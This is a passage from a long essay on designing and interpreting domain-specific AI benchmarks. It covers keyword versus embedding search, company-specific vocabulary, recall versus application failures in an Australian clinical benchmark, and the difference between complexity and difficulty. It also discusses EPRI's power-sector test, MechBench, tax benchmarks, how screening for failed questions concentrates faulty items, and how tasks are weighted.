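and otherwise zero. First place earns 1 and third place 0.5. These are the average scores for keyword search and four of the seven embedding models:

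| Search method | Query names the terms | Query describes them |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keywords) | 0.773 | 0.545 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron | 0.841 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.779 | 0.608 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.764 | 0.492 |
| mE5-instruct | 0.591 | 0.361 |

Across both kinds of query, three of the seven embedding models scored below keyword search, a method from the 1990s, and only Llama-Embed-Nemotron beat it by a wide margin. BGE-M3's score fell even more than keyword search's when the queries lacked the terms, although embedding models are meant to match by meaning. The test probably favors keyword search, because GPT-5 wrote each query while looking at the passage and deliberately reused its terms. Kim concedes that real queries are more varied and often ambiguous.

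He also translated the queries into six languages. Engineers tend to keep English terms when they search in their own language, so he left the terms in English in one set and translated everything in the other. BGE-M3 averaged 0.655 on the first set and 0.315 on the second. Translating every word of a technical benchmark into Korean or French therefore makes it harder than the searches engineers do in practice.

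Embeddings struggle most with identifiers. *Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) gives the example of searching a set of engineering drawings for the dimensions of Pier-3 on Bridge-A. The pages for different bridges are worded almost alike, so their embeddings lie close together and an embedding search can rank the wrong bridge first, while a keyword search matches "Bridge-A" exactly. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) recommends combining the results of both kinds of search for papers on silicon detectors, which are full of acronyms such as LGAD and DMAPS.

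Search results also depend on how carefully the search is set up. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of searching program code, embedding models did better than keyword search when both used short chunks of text. When keyword search could use its own best chunk size, no embedding model kept a statistically significant lead. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) reports an even larger effect on Bengali farming advice, where farmers' words differ from those in the official documents. The best of six embedding models found 46% of the right passages in its first ten results. Changing one setting, so that the model treated queries and documents as the same kind of text, cut this to 6%.

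Some embedding failures have nothing to do with vocabulary. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) shows that the number of values in an embedding limits which combinations of documents a model can return. Extra training on the same kind of text brought no real improvement, so unfamiliar language wasn't the cause. Keyword search did far better on the paper's test, but its score fell by more than 89% when the researchers replaced words with synonyms, compared with 39% for one embedding model.

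Benchmark builders need to record whether the right passage reached the model. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the search index missed a part number or the model failed to understand the part.

### Words that only one company uses

General models can't have learned terms used only inside a company. *X-SYNTH* (2026) describes a seller who received an email headed "Create FZ for PO". Claude Opus 4.6 followed the account history and the email thread but noted that it didn't know either abbreviation, and it concluded that there was no new business to file. FZ stood for "Formal Zone", the company's name for filing new business. The developers' system worked this out from 47 of the seller's earlier interactions. The failure is plausible, although the developers chose the example to promote their system.

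Ordinary phrases can also have meanings specific to one company. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) gives the example of a "qualified opportunity", which each firm's sales staff define for themselves. It argues this point without providing measurements.

Chen, Wenz and colleagues (2024) measured this problem in *BEAVER*, and a later revision covers models from late 2025. The task is to turn a question into a query in SQL, the language of databases. The researchers obtained a month of real queries from three organisations, including a university's IT department and the operator of a residential building. Review left 254 queries, too few for their purpose, so they broke these into templates, had GPT-5.2 recombine the templates into new queries, and asked database specialists to check every one. This brought the total to 9,128.

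One question concerns rooms "in the Stata building", but the table of rooms contains no building names. A different table lists the Ray and Maria Stata Center under the number 32, and the query has to filter on 32. A model can find this number, but only if it checks the second table.

The best combination of model and method got 11.4% of the queries right. The same method reached 62.9% on Spider 2.0, a hard benchmark built on public databases. Chen and colleagues then told the models which tables and columns to use and how to join them, and gave them facts such as the number 32 and a breakdown of the question into parts. With all of this help, GPT-5.2's score rose from 10.8% to 30.1%.

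Averaged over seven models, the same method solved 32.0% of simple queries that needed private knowledge, 7.2% of complex queries that didn't, and 5.4% of complex queries that did. So complexity was the larger obstacle. It is unclear how much the vocabulary hindered the models, because the published set contains no simple queries without private knowledge. Some of the 68% of failures on simple queries might have happened even if those queries had needed no private knowledge.

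Chen and colleagues also compared the filters in the models' queries, such as "building = 32", with those in the reference queries. Even when the models had been told the facts, the match rose only from 20.4 to 27.1 on a scale of 100. But the hint about the Stata building refers to a column in the table of buildings, while the reference query filters a column in the table of rooms, so a model that followed the hint exactly could return the right rooms and still count as a mismatch.

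Public benchmarks can only partly test a model's knowledge of private vocabulary. *BenchPress* (2025) concludes that, because of privacy rules, organisations have to test models on their own data in a secure environment before deploying them. For *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) instead invented a company and generated about 500,000 emails, chat messages, tickets and other documents around shared projects. They added misfiled and contradictory documents and wrote 500 questions. Although a benchmark based on an invented company can't test whether a model knows a real firm's codes, it can test whether the model notices an unknown code and finds its meaning, which is the ability that carries over to other firms.

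### Knowing a rule and applying it

A model may not know a rule, which is a recall failure, or it may be given the rule and apply it wrongly, which is an application failure. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

Epstein, a general practitioner and researcher in Melbourne, designed AusClinBench to tell them apart. He wrote 142 questions from official Australian sources on medicine subsidies, doctors' billing, vaccination and screening, the medical regulator's requirements, and warning signs that call for urgent care. Between July and October 2026 he gave each question to 28 models twice, first alone and then with the exact clause the answer came from.

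Models fill in named fields, and an answer is correct only if every field matches the key, so scoring involves no judgement. The question about Google reviews has two fields, whether the advertising is permitted and the maximum penalty. Given the question alone, 12 of the 28 models got both right, and all 28 did when the clause was included.

Without the clauses, accuracy ran from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Epstein then sorted the pairs of answers, one with the clause and one without, by whether each was right:

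| Question alone | With the clause | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2,607 | 76.7% |
| Wrong | Right (recall failure) | 684 | 20.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong (application failure) | 81 | 2.4% |
| Right | Wrong | 26 | 0.8% |

Of the 791 pairs with at least one wrong answer, 684 (86%) were recall failures. The two smallest groups may be mostly noise, since 2.8% of outcomes changed when Epstein ran one model twice on the same questions.

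The clause often contains the answer, as with the A$60,000 penalty, which makes recall failures look more common than they are. Epstein found that recall failures made up 92% of failures on the 37 questions where the clause contained an answer from the answer key verbatim, and 81% on the others.

Exact matching created a different problem. In an early version, a model that answered "the entire limb" got no credit because the answer key had "entire_limb". Epstein gave nine such questions a fixed list of options and reran them, and the cases in which a model failed both with and without the clause fell from 107 to 16. Some of that drop came from no longer requiring models to match the key's wording, and some came because recognising an answer is easier than producing one, but he couldn't tell how much each contributed.

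A few of the failures to apply a rule are clearly real. One rule holds "unless there are exceptional circumstances", but 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applies, even though they were given that text.

Many recall failures came from outdated knowledge. On one question about a vaccine for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander adults, all 28 models were wrong without the clause, and 25 of them gave the previous recommendation. Epstein also traced the origins of 153 wrong answers from the July models but couldn't classify another 418. Of the 153, about two thirds matched superseded Australian rules, 22% matched rules from other countries, and 12% matched no rule at all. Web search helped all ten July models, which scored between 84% and 95% with it, so search fixes much of the problem even when the models aren't given the exact clause.

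### Declining to answer

A model can also decline a question in AusClinBench. A decline never counts as correct, but Epstein reports it separately from a wrong answer, because a clinic can pass a declined question to a person. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Small had nearly the same accuracy, 54.7% and 53.3%. But Haiku declined a fifth of the questions and answered 24.8% wrongly, while Mistral never declined and answered 46.7% wrongly. Part of the difference may arise because Epstein ran Haiku through a different service with looser control over the format.

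On five vaccination questions, the guideline makes no recommendation either way, and the correct answer is to say so. The models gave a recommendation anyway in 115 of 140 answers. Epstein paired each of these questions with one on the same topic that has a settled answer, to catch models that decline everything. Models got both right in only 23 of 140 pairs. Five questions are too few to rank models, but the design is easy to copy in engineering, where standards also leave some matters to the engineer.

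### One author and one wrong key

Epstein wrote every answer key himself, and nobody else has reviewed them. One key was wrong about how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive treatment after a first attack of acute rheumatic fever. Epstein had used a 2017 review, which gave ten years, or until age 21. The national guideline changed this in 2020 to five years, or until age 21 if that is later. As a result, nineteen models were marked wrong for giving the current rule, while eight were marked right for giving the old one.

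An automatic check was supposed to prevent this by fetching each source again and confirming that the quoted sentence is still there. The check can catch an edited web page, but it misses an old article that a newer guideline has replaced, because the article still contains the sentence. Agreement among models can't replace review either. On one billing question, eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source.

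Correcting the key moved each model's score by only 0.7 points. The correction matters more for the question Epstein wanted to settle, whether the leading model falls short of 95% accuracy. The present data can't answer that, but two more wrong keys among the answers marked correct for the leading model would show that it clearly falls short. Epstein also raised the threshold from 90% to 95% after seeing earlier results, and he discloses that a finding of failure would keep the project going. None of this casts much doubt on the finding about recall failures, which rests on hundreds of cases. Two other general practitioners are due to review the keys.

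### When having the rule is not enough

Results from Korean exam questions point the other way. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 label 7,340 questions from existing Korean benchmarks by how much judgement they require. At the lowest level, the answer is simply a remembered fact. At the highest, two or more rules could apply, and the model has to decide which one governs the case. GPT-5.4 placed 61% of the questions at the lowest level.

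They then created harder questions that need no extra knowledge. For each original question, a model listed the facts and rules behind it, and GPT-5.5 wrote a new question that relied only on those facts and rules but required more judgement. Without the list, 20.4% of the new questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% with it. After automatic and human checks, 287 of 1,964 candidates remained.

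On the matched questions, application failures rose from 37.3% to 76.9% of the errors made by three Korean models. These failures persisted when the models received the knowledge they needed. This is nearly the opposite of the AusClinBench result, and much of the difference comes from how the questions were chosen. Epstein picked precise rules with one checkable answer, so a model given the clause has little left to decide. Kim and colleagues started from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had failed, and discarded any new question that a weaker model could answer.

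Neither percentage therefore describes specialist work in general. A department that mostly looks up tariffs will see failures like Epstein's, while one that mostly decides which of two standards covers an unusual installation should expect more failures like those in *KLEAR*.

### A staged test

A benchmark could measure the mix for its own field by adding help one step at a time. The design below is a new proposal that combines ideas from these studies. None of the benchmarks described so far includes all of its steps.

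Take the slanted well from the drilling question, 4,000 metres long and 3,000 metres deep, full of mud with a density of 1,200 kilograms per cubic metre. The crew has just closed it after a kick. The item reads: "SIDPP is 2 megapascals. What mud density does the operator's manual require before drilling resumes?" The model answers four times, in separate sessions:

1. With the question alone.
2. With definitions added. A kick is an inflow from the rock, and SIDPP is the shut-in drill-pipe pressure, the extra pressure at the surface once the well is closed.
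3. With the rule added. In this invented manual, the new mud must balance the pressure in the rock and exceed it by 1 megapascal.
4. With a worked method added: a solved case with other numbers, in which someone divides the missing pressure by gravity and vertical depth and adds the result to the old density.

The answer is 1,302 kilograms per cubic metre. A model that leaves out the margin gets 1,268, and one that uses the length of the hole gets 1,276.

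Suppose a model gets 38 of 100 such items right with no help, 44 with a glossary, 70 with the relevant rules as well, and 79 with the procedures added too. The first gain, of 6, comes from items where unfamiliar words and codes held the model back, so a glossary would help. The gain of 26 comes from items where it failed to recall the rule, so better search would help. The gain of 9 comes from items where it had the rule but not the procedure, so written procedures would help. The other 21 items stay wrong even with all three kinds of help.

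*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the last kind of help by giving models written packages of expert procedures for 87 tasks. The average pass rate over 18 combinations of model and software rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. In finance it rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, and in industrial and physical systems from 23.9% to 39.6%. When three of the combinations had to write their own procedures first, they scored 8 to 12 points lower than with no procedures. The expert packages may also contain reference material and scripts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rules and how much from methods. Li and colleagues rejected packages that contained the solution to a particular task, and a worked method in the staged test needs the same safeguard.

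*AuDiR* (2026) offers a precedent for classifying each failed item by the first kind of help that corrects it. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 201 questions that required it to apply a rule to what it heard in a recording. It got 59 right unaided and 20 more when given the rule. It got the other 122 right only when the researchers told it what the recording contained. Lack of knowledge therefore did not explain most of the failures. A benchmark with engineering drawings needs a similar step, in which the model receives the drawing's contents as text.

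The order of the steps can distort the result, because a rule often explains its own terms. Giving the rule before the definitions for half of the items would show how much the order matters. Any extra text might also change an answer, so some items should come with a clause of similar length that is out of date or covers a neighbouring case. Epstein didn't test this, though real search engines return such clauses all the time. Builders should also run the question alone twice to measure noise. They should count the items that go from right to wrong as well as those that go from wrong to right, since many changes in both directions can cancel out.

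A specialist should read the 21 items that the model got wrong no matter what help it was given. Some will have a wrong answer key. In others, the model may have every fact and rule it needs but make a mistake in a long chain of steps.

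## Complexity and difficulty

Every model may fail a question because its answer key is wrong or because answering it takes a long chain of steps. Benchmark reports tend to call both kinds of question difficult, but telling them apart requires separate concepts of complexity and difficulty.

An item's difficulty is how often the systems tested get it wrong, for whatever reason. Its complexity is how many interdependent steps, sources and judgements it requires. Researchers measure difficulty by running models and counting the errors, and complexity by working through the item themselves. The question about the slanted well has low complexity because it requires only one formula, three numbers and the judgement to use the vertical depth. A page of a hundred additions also has low complexity, because no sum depends on another.

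Psychologists who study problem solving make the same distinction. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* defines difficulty as the proportion of people who succeed, and locates complexity in the material, the task and the situation. According to *Beyond Psychometrics*, treating the two as one thing leads to a circular argument, in which a task is hard because it is complex and we know it is complex because it is hard. It also leaves no way to explain why a task of fixed complexity is hard for one person and easy for another.

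### Simple items that models fail

*Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on the simple tasks that economists give people in experiments on effort. The models averaged 100% at adding three small numbers but struggled to count the zeros in a large grid, although economists had considered addition the more demanding task.

*Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) found a similar pattern in programming. Models wrote formal statements of what a function's result must satisfy, and the researchers measured complexity by counting the independent paths through the function's code. Fewer models failed the low-complexity tasks, but a few of those tasks were still too hard for many models.

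A question can also look hard because it is faulty. If the answer key for the slanted well gave 47.1 megapascals, the figure based on the length of the hole, every model that calculated correctly would be marked wrong, and the question would look like the hardest in the exam. Poor wording has a milder effect. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that in sets of algebra, science and common-sense questions, items with two or more writing flaws were harder than the rest.

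As models improve, faulty questions account for a larger share of their remaining errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined fifteen benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. On several, including the grade-school maths set GSM8K, the share of faulty questions was larger than the error rate reported for leading models.

### Long calculations that models get right

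PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026) tests how well models calculate the tax an American household owes and the benefits it receives. The calculations are intricate because the amounts depend on income, family and often one another. At the end of September 2026, GPT-6 Sol got 95.0% of the answers exactly right, for less than three cents per household. The reference answers come from PolicyEngine's own software, so a mistake in the software would count against the models.

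Changing only the test set-up can affect an item's difficulty. PolicyEngine's test software forced Claude Opus 5 to reply through a tool call, which switched off its extended reasoning, and the model scored 84.0%. It scored 90.0% on the same households when it could reason first.

Complexity usually does make items harder, and a simple model shows why. If a task has $n$ steps and a system gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, it gets the whole task right with probability

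$$p^n$$

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step calculation correctly 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 95% of the time. A small gain in per-step reliability can therefore make a long routine calculation easy for a system that often failed it before.

*Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) tested whether five models could work out whom a chain of personal relations refers to, like "the friend of Ann's parent". Their average accuracy fell from 93.0% at complexity level 3 to 82.4% at level 6. This decline is slightly steeper than it would be if each level added one equally reliable step, in which case accuracy at level 6 would be the square of accuracy at level 3, or about 86%.

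Difficulty also depends on who takes the test and when. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on four simplified accounting tasks. They were hired by Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with work by experts, and most of their attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average, but Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. The tasks were as complex as before and still difficult for accountants, but no longer difficult for the best models.

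### Complexity that belongs to the job

Anyone can make an item more complex by adding steps. The added complexity is meaningful only when the job itself has it.

At one stage of cementing a well, the hole contains drilling mud, a spacer fluid and cement, one above the other. The engineer has to add up the pressure from each fluid, calculated over its own vertical height, and check that the total won't fracture the rock. An item with three fluids is more complex than the earlier drilling question because cementing is more complex. An item that gives the depth in furlongs and hides the mud density in a riddle also has extra steps, but a model that failed it might still be good at cementing.

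*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), a guide to writing tasks that AI agents do at a computer's command line, also says that difficulty should come from the problem, not from scarce computing resources, wordy instructions or trick formatting. It adds that making a task bigger doesn't make it better. This last point suits programming puzzles more than office work. When a client sends a tax adviser a hundred documents, the adviser has to go through them all, and keeping track of them is part of the service.

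Builders could settle such cases by asking a practitioner to write down the steps of a recent real job. Any step in the test item that was not part of the job should be removed, and it is worth adding steps the item lacks, which often include noticing that something is missing.

### EPRI's power-sector benchmark

EPRI's power-sector benchmark became much harder when the answer format changed, even though the engineering stayed the same. According to the American Public Power Association, 94 experts wrote more than 2,100 questions and answers on 35 topics, drawing on EPRI's reports and other public sources. Leading models scored 83% to 86% on the multiple-choice questions, but accuracy fell by an average of 27 points when EPRI asked for written answers. On the questions meant for experts, the top models scored between 46% and 71%. *Advanced AI fails test on grid knowledge* (Behr, 2025) reports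 a lower top score of 63%, for GPT-5.

Raphael, EPRI's chief AI officer, says the structure of multiple-choice questions helps the models. Guessing is one way in which it could. With four options, a model that knows a share $x$ of the answers scores on average

$$x + \frac{1-x}{4}$$

A model that knows 80% scores 85%, so guessing explains only 5 points of a gap of 27.

The headline figures also come from different phases of the test. Slides from EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) show the scores for four models, with harder questions given more weight:

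| Model | Multiple choice, no tools | Multiple choice, web search | Written answers, web search | Drop between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 88% | 88% | 52% | 36 points |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 88% | 64% | 24 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 88% | 63% | 25 points |

The 27 very probably comes from the drops in the last column, which average 26.5 points. Both scores in that comparison include web search, so the tools don't explain the drop. The 83% to 86% is from the first phase, in which models had no tools, so subtracting 27 from 85 gives 58% rather than the 61.5% that the written answers averaged.

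For a score of 88%, the formula implies that the models knew 84% of the answers, so guessing accounts for 4 points of the 26.5-point drop. If they could always rule out two of the four options, guessing would account for 12 points. To explain the whole drop, the models would have to pick the right option on 69% of the questions they couldn't answer in writing. They probably do better than guessing, because the options show what kind of answer is expected, including the units and the level of detail, and a model can check each option against the facts.

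The drop has two other possible explanations, both unrelated to the models' ability. EPRI said in a press release that it asked the same questions in both forms, but it reworded only a subset of them. If the multiple-choice average covers all 2,100 questions, some of the drop may come from which questions it chose to reword. The other possible cause is the marking, which is done by software, according to the EPRI Journal, though specialists can review high-stakes items and unusual cases. Automatic marking can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly, as it did with "the entire limb" in AusClinBench.

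EPRI's experts also labelled questions as easy, medium or hard, roughly according to whether an early-career engineer, an experienced engineer or a specialist should be able to answer them. The labels are based on how people would be expected to do, and models' scores don't always match them. Preliminary results in *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) appear to show that models averaged 96% on easy questions about outage coordination and 52% on hard ones. On emergency operations, however, they averaged 48% on easy questions and 82% on hard ones.

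Models averaged 82% on emergency operations and 88% on its medium questions, so at most about 15% of the topic's questions can have been easy. If the topics are equal in size, that is nine questions or fewer, and four bad ones would be enough to produce the odd result. Outsiders can't easily check this because EPRI lists no public datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

All these models date from 2025. EPRI now updates the benchmark as new models come out and, in *The Power Sector's AI Benchmarking Hub*, still reports lower accuracy on short written answers and expert-level tasks.

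### MechBench and answers that a program can check

*MechBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, adds steps as well as changing the form of the answer. It tests models on parallel mechanisms, in which several limbs connect a moving platform to a fixed base, as in many flight simulators. The limbs form closed loops, so turning one joint forces others to move, and an engineer can't analyse the joints one at a time.

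The standard part has 1,791 questions. A typical one describes a mechanism with 10 independent joint motions, 7 of which become dependent when its loops close, and asks how many ways it can still move. Answering it takes one subtraction. The 550 challenge questions require the model to analyse a described mechanism in full, or to modify, complete or design one.

For a design, the model submits a list of rigid parts and joints, with the position and axis of each joint. A program then checks:

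1. whether the data describe a mechanism at all, since an invalid structure scores zero;
2. whether the loops close, so that the limbs actually meet the platform;
3. whether the design respects the task's limits on limbs and joints;
4. whether the platform can make the required motions and no others;
5. in some tasks, whether it can follow a path over a real distance, and not just start along it.

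Designs can earn part marks, but some of the checks are compulsory.

The fourth check needs some mathematics. Engineers describe a small motion with six numbers, three for rotation and three for translation. A platform that can slide anywhere on a table has two basic motions, along the length and the width. Two diagonal motions describe the same freedom equally well, so comparing a model's list with the reference number by number would fail correct answers. Xia and colleagues compare the sets of motions that the lists generate. One standard way to do this is to write the lists as the columns of two matrices, $A$ and $B$, and test whether

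$$\operatorname{rank}(A) = \operatorname{rank}(B) = \operatorname{rank}([A\;B])$$

where $[A\;B]$ puts the columns side by side and the rank counts the independent ones. If the model's list contains a motion that the platform can't make, the combined matrix has a higher rank than $B$.

All scores are out of 100. Xia and colleagues give overall standard scores for GPT-5.6-Sol and MechGPT. The other standard scores here are weighted averages of their results for six abilities.

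| Model | Standard | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.1 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95.2 | 47.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81.0 | 8.9 |
| MechGPT | 62.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-8B Chat | 49.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B Base | 41.4 | 7.4 |

The three leading models score within a point of each other on the standard questions but are almost 13 points apart on the challenge questions. The standard scores would not help someone choose among the three for mechanism design.

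Xia and colleagues looked more closely at 214 questions about mobility. GPT-5.6-Sol always gave the right number and type of motions, but its six-number description of the platform's motion passed the strict check only 23.8% of the time. It could say what kind of motion the mechanism allowed without working out the motion from the geometry, and an engineer needs the geometry to build the mechanism.

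As with EPRI, the two parts differ in form as well as complexity. About two thirds of the questions in the standard part and a small development set are multiple choice, while the challenge part requires data in an exact format. Some evidence suggests that form isn't the main cause of the gap. When experts re-marked a sample of 150 standard questions, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 97.8 on open-ended questions and 96.4 on multiple choice, but 79.0 on fill-in questions. The re-marking lowered its overall score on the sample from 94.8 to 91.1, so the 96 may be a few points too high.

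No model earned any credit on 35 tasks that ask for a mechanism to follow a given path. Such a result usually suggests that the tasks are broken, so Xia and colleagues checked whether they could be solved. All 35 reference designs passed the scoring program, and for ten tasks the team also built independent designs that earned full marks. When they altered an axis, a joint type or the path, the program rejected the design or limited its score. The difficulty therefore comes from the design problem itself, which few benchmarks establish so carefully.

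### What extra training did for MechGPT

To see whether training on material from the field would close the gap, Xia and colleagues made MechGPT from Qwen3-8B Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it first on 9,869 papers, textbooks and teaching documents, then on question-and-answer examples. They kept the sources of the test questions, and anything derived from them, out of the training material.

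MechGPT scored 21 points higher than its base model on the standard questions and 11 points higher on the challenge questions. Mobility questions make up just over half of the challenge part and account for about four fifths of the gain there. Training lowered the score on completing a partly specified mechanism from 51.9 to 25.0.

GPT-OSS 20B, a larger general model, beat MechGPT by almost 19 points on the standard questions but scored half as much on the challenge questions. MechGPT may have learned something about analysing mechanisms that a knowledge test doesn't measure. It may also have learned to write answers that the program can read, which matters because an unreadable structure scores zero. GPT-5.6-Sol, which had no special training in mechanisms, scored more than three times as high as MechGPT. A small tuned model can do well on a narrow judgement task, as Bridgewater's did, but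 these results give no reason to expect the same on long design problems.

### Missing records and questions nobody asked

MechBench's items generally state the conditions the model needs, though some deliberately omit one for the model to identify. Information from clients is less orderly. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) extends to tax work with DAYJOB: Tax, in which an agent receives a client's request and a folder of records and produces a tax return, a set of workpapers or advice. The set has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, with a median of 30 files per assignment and a maximum of 123.

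The complexity is mostly in the records. One folder contains a photograph of a handwritten receipt, which the agent has to read and reconcile with the spending records. In another, an industrial company believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states, so it may owe tax in all of them. In a third, a separating couple wants to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 told them, without verifying it, that they weren't legally married, and based its advice on that.

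Some assignments require the model to raise an issue that the client didn't ask about. In one, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. Under the usual American rule, a seller who has lived in a home for two of the previous five years can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. Anna would qualify on either date, but no longer from about the end of August 2027. OpenAI's Astra mentioned this deadline in none of its five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five.

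A good adviser would probably warn Anna about the deadline, since house sales get delayed. But she asked about two dates, both months before the deadline, and another competent adviser might leave the warning out. Items like this test something valuable, but they depend more on one expert's opinion about what a client needs to hear.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model attempted every assignment five times, as with Anna's, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250, and the differences are too small to rank the three. An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, which is nearly as strict as the all-or-nothing rule in GDP.pdf.

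Surge AI says that tax experts wrote the assignments and that each went through three layers of review, which included checking that it could be solved. But as a data vendor, Surge AI benefits from low scores, so it is useful to compare its test with tests made by others.

In *TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab research group, the agent also has to ask for missing information. It prepares a federal tax return for one of 55 invented taxpayers and can get some facts only by questioning a simulated taxpayer, who answers just the question asked. An accountant reviewed every case. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 64.0% of the returns with every checked field correct.

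The same model scored 93.7% on PolicyBench, 64.0% on TaxLab and 9.2% on DAYJOB: Tax. The tasks grow more complex across the three benchmarks, but the scoring rules also get stricter. PolicyBench gives credit for each correct amount, whereas TaxLab's 64.0% counts only whole returns without a mistake. Counted by field, Claude Fable 5.1, the best model on TaxLab, was right 91.9% of the time, close to its 90.8% on PolicyBench. The drop from PolicyBench to TaxLab may therefore be mostly due to how the errors are added up. The step to DAYJOB: Tax is larger and combines harder fields, messier records, questions the client did not ask and a strict pass mark. Nobody can tell how much each contributed without a version of the assignments in which the files are tidy and the client asks the right question.

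Plain tax questions are no longer an informative test. Vals AI stopped testing new models on *TaxEval* (2026) in September because scores had levelled off, although the best was only 80.38%.

### Keeping only the questions that models fail

When models have nearly mastered a test, its builders often filter their draft questions and keep only those the models still get wrong. This also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a model's correct answer to them is marked as an error. Humanity's Last Exam began with this kind of filtering, and audits have since disputed part of its answer key.

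Suppose that 50 of 1,000 draft questions are faulty. Models miss 95% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones.

| | Drafts | Share that models miss | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 50 | 95% | 47.5 |
| Sound | 950 | 10% | 95 |

The builder keeps 142.5 questions, of which 47.5, exactly a third, are faulty. In general, if a share $f$ of the drafts is faulty, and models miss a share $a$ of the faulty drafts and $b$ of the sound ones, the faulty share among the questions kept is

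$$\frac{fa}{fa + (1-f)b}$$

The problem grows as models improve, because $b$ falls while $a$ hardly changes. If models miss only 2% of the sound drafts, 71% of the questions kept are faulty.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured this effect in image recognition, using images whose labels people had rechecked. Each time a screen halved the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4. At that rate, the invented screen, which keeps 14% of the drafts, would raise the share of faulty drafts from 5% to only about 13%. The measured rise may be smaller than in the invented example because image models train on labels with similar errors and reproduce some of them, which makes mislabeled images look easy. At the extreme, the rise was larger than this rate predicts. Of the images in one test set that all 66 models got wrong, 67% had wrong labels, compared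 with a predicted 46%.

Bad items don't always change a benchmark's results much. ImageNet-Hard is a set of images chosen because models fail them, and 32% of those taken from the original ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Scoring against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point and moved no model in the top ten by more than two places. A screened benchmark may rank models reasonably well even when many of its items can't be used as evidence of any particular skill.

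Builders can check the items before or after the screen. The Korean exam benchmark *KMMMU* (2026) checked them before. It took answer keys from the original sources and had people verify the questions. It then ran four models in turn over 68,214 questions and removed every question that any of the models answered correctly, which left 3,466. In the invented example, a check that cut the faulty share of the drafts from 5% to 0.5% would reduce the faulty share after screening to 4.6%.

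Checking afterwards takes less work, because experts read about 143 questions instead of 1,000. If they catch four out of five faulty ones, 9% of the remaining questions are still faulty. PetroBench's specialist review also started from the models' failures, but questions the models answered correctly could still be included. Builders who do screen could also plant some questions with deliberately wrong keys among the drafts and count how many get through.

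Checking cannot restore the questions that the screen removed. In the example, the models answered 90% of the sound drafts correctly but score close to zero on the finished benchmark. A utility that saw only the second figure might conclude that the models were useless for work they mostly do well.

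## Which work the questions stand for, and how many are needed

If a benchmark's builder keeps only the questions that models fail, the score covers just those questions, which may be a small part of a job. Any benchmark score means little unless the builder states which work the questions represent.

Statisticians call the list they sample from a sampling frame. For a benchmark, the frame is the list or description of real work that the items come from, such as a year of job tickets at a utility or a national catalogue of occupations. Content coverage is the share of the frame that the items address. PetroBench has 300 questions in each of four formats, an even split that does not reflect the work an oil company does in a year.

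### Frequency, value and the cost of mistakes

Suppose the engineers in a drilling office write daily reports, estimate costs and, after a kick, calculate the new mud density.

| Task | Number a year | Hours each | Loss from a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily report | 800 | 1 | $200 |
| Cost estimate | 180 | 10 | $3,000 |
| Kick calculation | 20 | 5 | $100,000 |

Model A gets 95% of the reports right, 60% of the estimates and 70% of the kick calculations. Model B gets 85%, 80% and 50%. If $p_j$ is a model's accuracy on task type $j$ and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, its overall score is

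$$\sum_j w_j p_j$$

Tasks can be weighted by how often they come up, how many paid hours they take (a rough measure of economic value), or how much money the office could lose if every answer were wrong.

| Weights based on | Reports | Estimates | Kicks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 80% | 18% | 2% | 88% | 83% |
| Paid hours | 30% | 67% | 4% | 71% | 80% |
| Possible loss | 6% | 20% | 74% | 69% | 58% |

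Model A's 88% is its chance of getting a randomly chosen task right. Its 71% is the share of the office's hours spent on tasks it would get right, and its 69% is the share of the possible loss that it avoids. If nobody caught the mistakes, A's would cost $824,000 a year and B's $1,132,000.

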